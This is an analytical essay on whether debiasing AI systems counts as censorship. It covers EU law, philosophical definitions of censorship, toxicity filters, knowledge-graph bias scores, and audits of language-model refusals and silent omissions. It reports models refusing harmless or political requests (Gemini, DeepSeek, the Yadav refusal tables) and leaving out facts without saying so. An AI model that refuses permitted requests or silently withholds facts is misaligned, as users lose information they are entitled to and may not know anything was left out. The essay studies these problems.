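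Developers often need to know people's ethnicity or religion to find out whether a system treats groups differently, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The EU's AI Act permits its use for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions. To debias a system in the EU, developers may therefore collect sensitive data that the finished system is supposed to ignore.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses but do not apply yet. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the EU's rules were unclear and overlapping. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on August 2, 2028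 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so its norm comes from legislation instead of being left to each developer. That gives the norm a democratic basis and lets courts interpret it. But Article 10 does not specify which statistical measure of fairness a developer should use.

A company that sells the same model in the EU and the United States may have to satisfy several of these authorities. For example, it might adjust a recruitment model to reduce a gap between ethnic groups, as Article 10 may require. If it offers that model to a US agency, the agency can ask about the adjustment under OMB's guidance, because the company made the change to comply with another government's rules. If it sells the model to American employers without mentioning the change, it could also face a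 charge of deception under the FTC's proposed reading of the law.

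## When removing an attribute counts as censorship

Whether debiasing can be censorship depends partly on how censorship is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. Cohen and Cohen give one of the broadest definitions in *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*. They hold that one party censors another by intentionally taking away some of its freedom to communicate.

Their definition is morally neutral. Under it, parents censor their children when they make them be quiet at bedtime, and an editor censors an author by rejecting a manuscript. But the definition requires intent, so a neighbour whose lawnmower drowns out a conversation is not a censor.

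J. P. Messina's book *Private Censorship* defines censorship by its motive. *Caveat Censor*, Friedland's review of the book, quotes its definition of censorship as an attempt to suppress expression because it is dangerous, threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or harms the suppressor's interests. By this definition, an editor censors a manuscript by rejecting it because it is heretical, but not by rejecting it because it is dull.

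The two definitions can give different answers about debiasing. Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to tell jokes about women drivers. The company is suppressing a kind of expression because it considers that expression harmful, which fits Messina's definition. Under Cohen and Cohen's definition, somebody has to lose a freedom to communicate, and it is hard to say who that would be. The company has restricted its own product, and users can still tell such jokes themselves.

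Censorship can also wrong the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* gives the example of a ban on Karl Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the people with the best reason to complain would be living adults who want to read the book and make up their own minds. This argument suits AI better than one about speakers' rights, because a model that withholds a fact deprives its users of that fact whether or not anyone counts as the speaker. However, philosophers developed the argument for states, which claim authority over what citizens may hear, and a company that edits its chatbot claims no such authority.

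### Whether a private company can censor

Elford (2026) observes in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?* that debate about free speech no longer focuses only on the state. Cohen and Cohen think that private parties can obviously censor. They point out that if only governments could do it, the first word of "government censorship" would be redundant. They imagine a teacher at a private college who tells the women in a class to keep quiet during a discussion of abortion, on the grounds that they have nothing valuable to contribute. It would be odd to deny that this is censorship just because the state does not employ the teacher.

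Cohen and Cohen also argue that companies usually have a right to censor, because a social media platform is property and owners may exclude people from their property except in an emergency. Critics reply that the big platforms have become the modern town square. Cohen and Cohen answer that speakers can instead stand on a pavement, rent a billboard or write to a newspaper. These alternatives may cost more or work less well, but that alone does not entitle anyone to use another person's property. If all the major platforms conspired to exclude people who campaign for, say, immigration reform, Cohen and Cohen would call this unjust, but they would still ask why the state should intervene when the public could boycott the companies.

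Others want to hold companies to a higher standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matthew Kramer's view that the large platforms have become public forums and so have roughly the same duties as states. A more moderate view is that platforms perform some government functions and so may have a duty to be open and accountable.

American law is closer to Cohen and Cohen's position. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas social media laws, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment can protect a company that compiles and curates other people's speech. It added that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. The case was about platforms, though, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether the protection would still apply if a company let an AI decide what to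 remove. A legal right to curate also doesn't rule out censorship. In the introduction to *New Directions in the Ethics and Politics of Speech*, the collection in which the chapter appeared, Messina argues that people can have a reasonable complaint about censorship against a company that is acting within its rights.

The argument from substitutes is weaker for chatbot users than for people banned from a platform. A banned speaker knows about the ban and can look for another outlet, but someone who receives an incomplete answer may not know there is anything more to look for.

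### Four criteria

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a removal:

- Does it take away an inference, a fact or a viewpoint?
- Who decides, and how much power do they have over what other people can find out?
- Does the operator disclose it?
- Can users reverse it or get the same information elsewhere?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the content of a restriction matters. A state that bans all discussion of abortion violates free speech, but banning only the arguments for abortion rights is worse because it takes a side. People need facts to form their own opinions, so a false inference drawn by a machine has less claim to protection than a fact does. People may have a right to hear each other's mistaken opinions, but few users want a reference system to add its own mistakes.

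Power is a matter of degree. Cohen and Cohen say that the extent of censorship depends on how many people it affects, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long. Deleting material from a training corpus that dozens of developers use therefore matters more than deleting it from one phone app.

Messina's book proposes a similar test. Friedland quotes five questions from it, including whether the censoring party acts openly or covertly and whether it has something close to a monopoly. Friedland calls the questions reasonable but complains that the book gives business leaders no reason to care about the answers. The same complaint applies to the four criteria above, which can show how serious a removal is but not that a company has a duty to avoid it.

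These factors also can't be added up into a score. Almost anyone would call it censorship if a government secretly and permanently removed a political opinion from every chatbot in a country, but hardly anyone would if a company openly stopped one program from drawing a false conclusion. Most debiasing falls between these cases.

### Four ways to treat the list of presidents

Whether removing an attribute counts as censorship depends heavily on the details, as the all-male list of US presidents shows. An operator worried about that list could respond in at least four ways.

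| Treatment | What users lose | Whether they can tell | Is it censorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the inference that a president must be male | A false statement about the law | Perhaps not, but they lose nothing true | No |
| Delete gender from the records | A fact about each president | Only if they look for it | Depends on the purpose and on whether other copies exist |
| Refuse to discuss the pattern | A whole topic | Yes | Yes, in an open form |
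| Depict past presidents as women | An accurate picture of the past | Only if they already know the history | More a falsehood than censorship |

Blocking the inference doesn't remove any facts. A user can still ask whether a woman has ever been president and learn that none has. But an operator could go too far by blocking every general statement about presidents and gender, including the true statement that all presidents so far have been men.

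The effect of deleting gender depends on where it happens. If a company deletes it from its own copy of the data before training a careers program, the public record does not change. If the editors of a public knowledge graph deleted it everywhere, a student could no longer use the graph to compare the United States with countries that have had female leaders. Researchers would also lose a way to look for bias. Das and colleagues needed recorded genders to audit Wikidata.

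DBpedia had no triple for gender when Janowicz and colleagues ran their experiment. Cohen and Cohen's definition of censorship requires intent, so a gap that nobody created on purpose does not count. But a student who wants the information is no better off than if somebody had deleted it.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines hard censorship as an explicit refusal to address a topic, which would include refusing to discuss the pattern. It defines soft censorship as the silent omission of facts or viewpoints from an answer. For example, a chatbot might discuss why no woman has been president but mention only prejudice among voters, or only the small number of women who have run. Its users would get one side of an argument without knowing it, even though the chatbot would seem more helpful than one that refused. Users who met a refusal would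 at least know to look elsewhere.

Depicting past presidents as women does not have to mislead anyone. An artist who asks for a female Abraham Lincoln knows the picture is fictional. But if a teacher asks for portraits of the first five presidents and the program quietly makes three of them women, the class gets a false record. The change also hides the barriers that kept women out of office, and pupils might conclude there were none. Deery and Bailey raise a milder version of this worry about image searches for "CEO". Labeling the portraits as changed by the program would solve most of the problem.

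Any of these treatments becomes more serious when users can't switch to another system. China's rules on generative AI, for example, make every public chatbot refuse some political questions.

### Debiased models that deny real differences

The evidence on what AI systems leave out comes from research on debiasing and on two practices that people often confuse with it. Toxicity filtering removes insults, slurs and sexual material from training data or answers. Political refusal means declining to answer sensitive political questions. A developer can do any of these without the others, so a study of refusals about politicians can't show that debiasing suppresses facts.

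In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, a study of debiasing, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) objected to the common assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 of which rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

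They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer is to treat two groups differently, and in the other half it is to treat them the same. Four sets are descriptive, meaning that facts or laws determine the answers. For example, a US shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other four, the answers depend on values, such as whether a white American should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

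They used two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly identifies a difference, M the number on which it misses one or gets it the wrong way round, and F the number on which it claims a difference where there is none:

difference awareness = A/(A + M)

contextual awareness = A/(A + F)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where a real difference exists and 1,000 where none does. It gets 600 of the real differences right and claims 200 false ones, so its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. After being told to avoid bias, it gets 300 right and claims 50 false ones. Its contextual awareness rises to 300/350, or about 0.86, because it makes fewer unfounded distinctions. But its difference awareness falls to 0.30 because it now denies most of the real differences.

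Ten models were tested in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models tended to have better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing instructions from earlier research to the questions and tested three of the larger models. One instruction asks for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell more on the questions about values, where a lower score may only mean that the model now applies different values from the researchers'. The declines on factual questions are harder to defend. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were after it was instructed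 to be fair.

This is direct evidence that debiasing can remove a fact along with a stereotype. But it covers only instructions added to a question, not erasure methods that alter a model's embeddings. The questions were also multiple choice, and many concern the United States. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may do better. Prompting models to notice differences instead didn't solve the problem in these tests, because it also led them to find more differences that weren't there.

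Whether the false denials are censorship depends on the definition. The people who wrote the instructions wanted to prevent stereotyping, and nothing suggests they wanted to hide employment statistics. Under Cohen and Cohen's definition, the loss is therefore an accident rather than censorship. But a student who asks about the workforce still gets a wrong answer with no warning.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about removing associations, as well as facts. A model needs the link between women and shopping to recognise the stereotype when someone uses it, even though that link may seem harmful.

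### Google's images of people

In the best-known failure of this kind, Google's Gemini drew black and female Nazi soldiers in early 2024. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

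Google paused the feature about three weeks after launching it. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that some of the responses, which resulted from an attempt to reduce another bias, had "shown bias". Google brought back images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying customers.

By the four criteria, the images replaced facts with falsehoods, they came from a very powerful company, and users could not tell from them that the model had been tuned. But anyone could check the images against a history book, and Google reversed the change quickly. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. He was defending his company, but his explanation is plausible, since nobody at Google had an obvious reason to want pictures of black Nazis.

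People noticed the error because they knew what German soldiers looked like in 1943. If the program had shown a third of doctors in 19th-century Denmark as women, most users would probably have believed it.

### Word lists and toxicity filters

Toxicity filters can exclude the people their designers hope to protect. A well-documented example is the filter used for C4, a corpus of web pages that Google researchers built in 2019 to train language models. They discarded every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

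Two years later, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the pages this had removed by topic and found that only about 31% were mainly sexual. Others covered subjects such as medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of them contained nothing offensive. It removed about 42% of the pages in African-American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with about 6% of those in English associated with white speakers.

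Xu and colleagues studied a later stage of the process in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They found that several methods for making a language model less toxic hurt its performance more on African-American English and text that mentioned minority groups than on English associated with white speakers. They traced the problem to the examples of toxic language used in these methods, in which harmless dialect and the names of minority groups often appear alongside abuse. A program trained on such examples can learn to treat the dialect as toxic.

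The people who chose the C4 list probably did not intend to remove gay people's writing, so Cohen and Cohen would not call it censorship. Since 2021, anyone who reuses the list has been able to find out what it does. Reusing it with that knowledge makes them responsible for the result but not censors under this definition, just as a neighbour is not a censor if he keeps mowing after realising that his lawnmower is drowning out a conversation.

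Developers have changed their methods since then. The Allen Institute for AI published a version of C4 without the word filter, so researchers can restore the missing pages. For its later corpus, Dolma (2024), the institute used programs trained to recognise hateful and sexual text instead of deleting every page with a listed word. These programs can take context into account, but they can also inherit the fault that Xu and colleagues found, because they too learn from labelled examples. Outsiders can check for this fault in an open corpus such as Dolma, but companies that keep their training data secret rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to tell whether they have solved it.

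Filters on a chatbot's answers can withhold information as well. An essay in Time (2024) describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian whom police arrested for obscenity in the 1960s. Both chatbots praised him for challenging the limits of free speech, but neither would give an example of how he did it. The essay acknowledges that much of what chatbots block is available through search engines or on YouTube, which makes the blocking much less serious than an arrest. Its authors worry more that companies might later build the same filters into search engines, word processors and email.

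Some filtering may help more people speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that hate speech can frighten its targets into silence, so restricting it protects their freedom of expression. A chatbot that insulted Muslim users would soon drive them away, and they would lose its other benefits. This supports blocking insults, but not using a word list that also deletes medical pages.

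### An audit in six languages

The largest body of evidence concerns political refusal. Noels and colleagues asked language models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They tested 14 systems from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, counting Gemini twice because they ran it both with default settings and with its optional safety filters off. They collected 156,486 answers, since not every model supports every language.

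Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page. It marked 3.3% of the answers (roughly 5,200) as refusals and another 8.8% as descriptions of the wrong person. The researchers left the wrong-person answers out of the rest of the analysis.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions in Russian very often, and they refused questions about people born in Russia most often. China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. When asked about the Chinese dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer. Gemini with its default filters had a high refusal rate in every language and most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries.

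Some of the refusals look deliberate. The two Russian models often returned the same prepared message to different questions, and Gemini's filters often blocked the answer and produced an error, which suggests somebody had written a rule. In other cases, the model only said it did not know the person. The evaluating program also got some labels wrong. For example, it counted a refusal when Gemini asked whether a question about Michael Collins meant the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut.

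Omissions are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of what an answer ought to include. Noels and colleagues used agreement between models instead. For example, if at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer associated a politician with a particular crime, the researchers counted it as soft censorship when another model left it out. They did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals, and counted missing praise as well as missing accusations.

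By this measure, GPT-4o left out at least one widely mentioned crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from one group of developed countries. China's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them. That would fit a strategy of answering politely and leaving out the awkward parts. But the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, so leaving out a crime for one person changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

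The method can misclassify short answers as censored, since Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates but also gave shorter answers. Most of the models were Western, so a Chinese or Russian model could look censored because it emphasised different things. If nearly all the models left out the same fact, the method would find no omission.

The refusals are therefore stronger evidence than the omissions. They support the claim that some companies restrict what their models will say about domestic politicians. But they provide almost no evidence about debiasing, because the researchers did not test whether anyone had tried to remove a social attribute. Noels and colleagues also first define censorship as deliberate, but drop that requirement in a footnote because outsiders often can't establish intent.

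### Refusals on political prompts

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate censorship from ordinary caution. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. For the other half, a language model took prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as protests in Hong Kong, and rewrote them to fit other countries.

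A model might refuse such a prompt because the request is harmful. So the researchers had GPT-4o extract each prompt's topics, then asked only whether the model could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal at this stage as censorship because the harmful request was gone. The table shows how often seven models refused, excluding irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

| Model | Refused the full prompt | Refused the topic |
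|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39% | 5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a smaller version based on Llama) | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the models practise some form of censorship, but they count any refusal rate above zero as censorship. The sharp drop in every model's refusals once the specific request was removed is more informative. It suggests that the request, rather than the subject, triggered many of the original refusals.

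They single out Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 as models that actively censor. Llama's 27% is unreliable because it describes only 13% of the model's replies to the topic questions; the other 87% were irrelevant or nonsensical. DeepSeek's 12% does not have this problem, but it is less than half of the model's original refusal rate, so it does not support their suggestion that most of its refusals reflect censorship.

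A second experiment used the erasure method LEACE to remove the concept of politics from two small models. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's fell from 21% to 9%. This suggests that Llama reacts strongly to political content. But erasure can damage a model's ability to recognise harm. LlamaGuard 3, a program that checks prompts for safety, stopped working altogether when the researchers applied LEACE to it.

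Rates of political refusal vary widely between models, but a refusal rate alone does not show who wanted the model to refuse or why. All the models in both studies are old by late 2026. Developers can change a model's refusals with further training or a new filter, so these figures may not apply to its successors.

### Decisions that silence nobody

Much debiasing has little to do with what anyone says or hears. Suppose an employer prevents its program for ranking job applications from using gender. Applicants can still write what they like, the recruiter can still read it, and nobody receives a false answer. The only change is that the ranking no longer depends on gender. Orchestras do something similar when they hold auditions behind a screen.

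Cohen and Cohen's definition of censorship covers even hanging up on a telemarketer. Someone could stretch it to cover the screen too, since the screen stops musicians from communicating with the jury through their appearance. But if the word applies this widely, calling something censorship is no longer a criticism.

The reply holds only if the program ignores gender and leaves the application unchanged. If it rewrote an applicant's CV and deleted the line about captaining the women's chess team, it would be interfering with what she had chosen to tell the employer.

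### Voices that are already missing

Defenders of debiasing can also point out that an uncorrected model excludes people. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) describes how this happens unintentionally. During training, a model improves its average score more by learning common words and phrases than rare ones, so it tends to treat unusual forms as noise. For example, models often treat Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, as a faulty version of Modern Standard Arabic, and users may find their own language "corrected".

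Boisnard also compared how models split parallel sentences in English and Arabic into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read. Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the system. More tokens make the same question more expensive and leave less room for the rest of a conversation. These counts show unequal service, but they are not enough to support the essay's much larger claim that the technology makes minority cultures "unthinkable".

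Boisnard does not call these gaps explicit censorship, and they aren't under any definition that requires intent. But their cause makes little difference to a user who wants to read or write Darija. People who object to debiasing because it limits what users can find out should object to these gaps too.

Gaps in the training data don't justify every correction. They are a good reason to add more Darija, but not to delete the gender of US presidents, because deleting it would not add the views of anyone the data leaves out.

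## Ranking attributes by a numerical bias score

Someone has to choose an attribute before it can be removed. Keidar and colleagues objected that earlier work on debiasing knowledge graphs left this choice to researchers' own ideas about which attributes cause problems. This may exaggerate some biases and miss others, especially those linked to attributes that few people consider sensitive, such as a postcode or first name. Keidar and colleagues scored the candidate attributes first to correct this and to answer the 2018 warning about censorship.

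### From an embedding to a table of scores

The user provides an embedding of a knowledge graph, a target relation for a classifier to predict, and the relations to score, such as gender or nationality. Keidar and colleagues used profession as the target throughout, so their classifier learned to predict people's professions from their embeddings. The program gives each relation up to three bias scores and puts them in a table. A person who knows the subject then decides which relations to debias.

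To score a relation, the program takes each of its values in turn, such as "French" for nationality, and compares the people who have that value with those who don't. The demographic parity distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' rates for each predicted profession. Suppose the classifier labels 50% of French people as actors, 30% as politicians and 20% as something else, while the figures for everyone else are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.20. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the two groups have no predicted profession in common.

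Keidar and colleagues call their second score the predictive parity distance and describe it as a comparison of precision. But the formula they give for each profession a is:

|P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 0)|

Here s is 1 for people who have the value and 0 for the rest. The formula computes the share of people who really have profession a that the classifier finds, which is recall, not precision. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) uses a formula of the same form under the name "equal opportunity".

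The two quantities can differ a lot. The scientist classifier that satisfied both kinds of parity has a precision gap of zero but a recall gap of 0.60, because it found 40% of the scientists in group A and all of those in group B. The second score therefore appears below as the recall gap.

### Translational likelihood

The third score, translational likelihood, comes from Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, and needs no classifier. They first tried a simpler method, comparing the plausibility scores that an embedding of Wikidata gave each profession for Barack Obama and for Michelle Obama. "Military commander" came out as one of the 20 most female professions, although the graph contained 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. The comparison reflected differences between these two people more than differences between men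 and women.

They therefore changed one person's embedding slightly and observed the effect. Every embedding method has a scoring function g, which is higher for triples that the embedding treats as more likely to be true. Let e be a person's embedding. The program moves it a small step in the direction that makes "male" more plausible and "female" less so:

e′ = e + α × (the gradient of g(e, gender, male) − g(e, gender, female))

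The gradient is the direction in which the difference grows fastest, and α is the size of the step, which Fisher and colleagues set to 0.01. The score for a profession p is the resulting change in its plausibility:

g(e′, profession, p) − g(e, profession, p)

The program averages this over everyone in the graph. A positive score for "banker" means that making people "more male" also makes them more plausible as bankers.

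In the version of TransE that Fisher and colleagues used, g is (h + r)·t, so the person's embedding cancels out and the score becomes α × (male − female)·p. For example, if the embedding of "male" minus that of "female" is (1, 0), "banker" is (0.6, 0.8), and α is 0.01, the score is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. The score is the dot product o·d from the projection method, multiplied by a constant.

In Wikidata, the 20 most male professions by this measure included "banker", "engineer" and "baritone", and the 20 most female included "nurse" and "nun". A nun is female by definition, and the score does not separate such cases from stereotypes. Fisher and colleagues declined to list the professions that should be allowed to vary with gender, because they thought the list depended on the user and the application.

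The score also depends on more than the number of men and women in each profession. Wikidata had 21,781 male and 270 female priests, a more lopsided ratio than for bankers (6,664 and 280), but "banker" scored 0.121 and "priest" only 0.089. Fisher and colleagues could not easily tell why, because each person's embedding reflects many connected facts.

### One score for many nationalities

Nationality has many possible values, and a ranking needs a single number for each relation. Keidar and colleagues took a simple average. If a relation s has n values t₁ to tₙ:

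score(s) = (1/n) × [score(t₁) + … + score(tₙ)]

Every value counts equally in an attribute's score, however many people have it. Suppose a graph contains 10,000 Americans, 5,000 Britons and 10 people from Tuvalu, with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The score for nationality is 0.4, while an average weighted by the number of people would be about 0.1.

Equal weights are well justified because serious bias against a small group should not disappear in an average dominated by Americans. But scores for small groups are less reliable. Suppose a classifier labels half of all people as actors and half as "other", and nationality makes no difference to its predictions. In a group of ten people, it will often label three or seven as actors instead of five. Chance alone would give such a group a demographic parity distance of about 0.25 on average. Keidar and colleagues dropped values that appeared fewer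 than ten times in the test data, so groups of this size could remain.

A relation with many small groups therefore tends to score higher than one with a few large groups, even if neither affects the classifier, which is a problem for any comparison of nationality with gender. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, point out that Keidar and colleagues do not discuss how their averaging affects what the score means.

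### Nationality, gender and languages

The first test used FB15K-237, a standard research dataset taken from Freebase, a large knowledge graph that has since closed. Keidar and colleagues scored only its three most common relations about people. They ran the test with four kinds of embedding: TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE. The table shows the range of the first two scores across the four embeddings, and the translational likelihood for each one.

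| Relation | Demographic parity distance | Recall gap | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.127–0.191 | 0.008–0.037 | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| Languages | 0.190–0.227 | none found | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| Nationality | 0.277–0.361 | 0.215–0.368 | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

With every embedding, nationality has the highest demographic parity distance and the highest recall gap, and all three relations rank in the same order by demographic parity distance. Keidar and colleagues suggest that these patterns come from the data or the classifier rather than from the embedding method. The averaging could also contribute, because its effect would be similar whichever embedding they used.

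Translational likelihood gives a different ranking. Gender comes first with TransE and DistMult, and languages come first with ComplEx and RotatE. Nationality comes last with three of the four. It has the highest scores in all embeddings on only the other two measures, but the caption of the paper's table recommends looking into nationality "as it has the highest bias scores in all embeddings". The main text more accurately calls the results for translational likelihood mixed.

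The size of this score also depends heavily on the embedding. The score for gender is more than 150 times as large with TransE as with RotatE, which does not mean that TransE is 150 times as biased. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that people should use the measure only to compare biases within one kind of embedding. Ranking relations within each column of the table would then be safe, but the top-ranked relation still differs between columns.

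The parity scores have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how good the classifier is. On FB15K-237, Keidar and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to assign each person one of the five most common professions or "other". It was right about half the time, but its average recall over the six classes was only 0.33 to 0.36, when random guessing would give 0.17. Keidar and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that guesses at random has a low demographic parity distance. A low score can therefore mean either that a relation has little influence or that the classifier has learned little.

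Schwertmann and colleagues later found a clear case of this when they predicted occupations from three embeddings of Wikidata. The gaps between men and women were at most 0.04 in both precision and recall. They were small because nearly all the predictions were wrong, with precision of only about 0.04 for either sex.

### Footballers' positions and first names

The second dataset, Wikidata5m, is a part of Wikidata with about five million entities. Keidar and colleagues scored its six most common relations about people. The main text says they used a random forest, but the appendix says they chose a small neural network. The network was right 63% to 70% of the time.

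| Relation | Demographic parity distance | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Position played on a team, or speciality | 1.11–1.26 | 0.06–0.14 |
| Sport | 0.64–0.78 | 0.00 |
| Given name | 0.51–0.63 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.52–0.55 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Languages spoken | 0.46–0.57 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Place of birth | 0.47–0.52 | 0.02–0.08 |

"Position played" has by far the highest demographic parity distance, followed by "sport". But Keidar and colleagues suggest not debiasing either, because both are related to a person's profession. A goalkeeper is a footballer, so ignoring position would make a classifier worse without making it fairer. They suggest debiasing only "given name", since a first name should not normally affect someone's profession.

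The decision is sensible, but the scores do not support it. Any cut-off for demographic parity distance low enough to include "given name" would also include "position played" and "sport" with every embedding, and citizenship with RotatE.

Keidar and colleagues point out that the recall gap is low for both "position played" and "sport". For "position played", this doesn't support their argument, because its recall gap is smaller than that of "given name" only with TransE (0.06 against 0.10). It is larger with ComplEx (0.14 against 0.11), RotatE (0.14 against 0.11) and DistMult (0.12 against 0.09). A cut-off for the recall gap could therefore select "given name" without "position played" only with TransE.

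The recall gap for "sport" is also hard to interpret. It is 0.0 with all four embeddings, which is rare in real data. The program may have had no second group to compare. For example, if every footballer in the data has football as their sport, the program can't compare their recall with that of footballers who play another sport.

Telling "given name" apart from "position played" therefore requires knowledge about names and football, which the program does not have. Keidar and colleagues accept that such judgments are necessary. They write that biases depend on context and culture, and that medical data may need to keep gender for a proper diagnosis, although a system that answers questions about historical figures should not be biased by it.

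Their treatment of nationality shows how much discretion this leaves. They suggest investigating it in FB15K-237, but their suggestion for Wikidata5m omits the corresponding relation, country of citizenship. The demographic parity distance for country of citizenship is close to that of "given name", and with RotatE it is higher. Many people would also say that citizenship should not affect someone's occupation, while others would point out that it often determines where a person may work.

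Keidar and colleagues hope to add a threshold that would label each relation biased or unbiased, possibly using a test of statistical significance. Such a test could help with the small groups by checking whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. But "position played" would probably pass the test more easily than anything else in the table, so the user would still have to override the program's label.

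### Whether the scores measure bias

Kraft and Usbeck's main criticism is that researchers in this field have barely validated their measures. Most treat a score as valid if it shows patterns that look like familiar stereotypes. They rarely check that it captures all the relevant aspects of, say, gender bias, such as the difference between hostile and benevolent sexism. They also give little guidance on how large a score must be to indicate strong bias, or even to rule out random variation.

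Keidar and colleagues provide an example of the first habit. With TransE, the professions that translational likelihood associated most with England rather than the United States included mathematician, biologist and physician, while those most associated with the United States included television director and screenwriter. Keidar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a historical stereotype, but their appendix also contains results that match no stereotype. With ComplEx and DistMult, "Prime Minister of Canada" is one of the five professions most associated with women, although only one woman, Kim Campbell, has held the office. With three of the embeddings, it is also one of the five most associated with speaking Hindi rather than English. A reader who saw only the England and United States results would trust the measure, but the results in the appendix would lead them to suspect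 that it was partly picking up noise.

Kraft and Usbeck found only one team that had compared such a measure with outside data. Du and colleagues (2022) showed that their scores for occupations correlated with the numbers of men and women in those jobs in the US census. This is better evidence than a resemblance to stereotypes, but it shows only that the scores reflect the workforce. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scores reflect unfairness or help decide whether a program should use what they measure.

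These tables are easy to misread, and the survey contains an example. Kraft and Usbeck report that Keidar and colleagues found "position played" to be the most consistently "gender-biased" relation. But the score measures how much predicted professions vary with the position someone plays, and the calculation does not use gender. It could not have, because Wikidata5m has no relation for gender, as Schwertmann and colleagues discovered when they tried to use it.

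Because of that gap, the ranking in the Wikidata5m table also omits gender, the attribute that researchers in this field test most often. Most first names indicate gender, so part of the score for "given name" may reflect gender bias. Names also carry information about language, ethnicity and age. An operator who erased them from the embedding might remove some of each without knowing which had caused the high score.

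### Whether different measures agree

If several measures ranked the same things in the same order, users would have some reason to trust them even without outside data. For knowledge graphs, the evidence is discouraging. Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, a different study from the audit of 21 regions, used the measure that Fisher and colleagues invented to rank occupations by gender bias in 12 countries and the Arabian Peninsula. They applied it to two embeddings of the same Wikidata facts, TransE and ComplEx, and compared the 20 most biased occupations on each list using Jaccard similarity:

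Jaccard similarity = occupations on both lists ÷ occupations on at least one list

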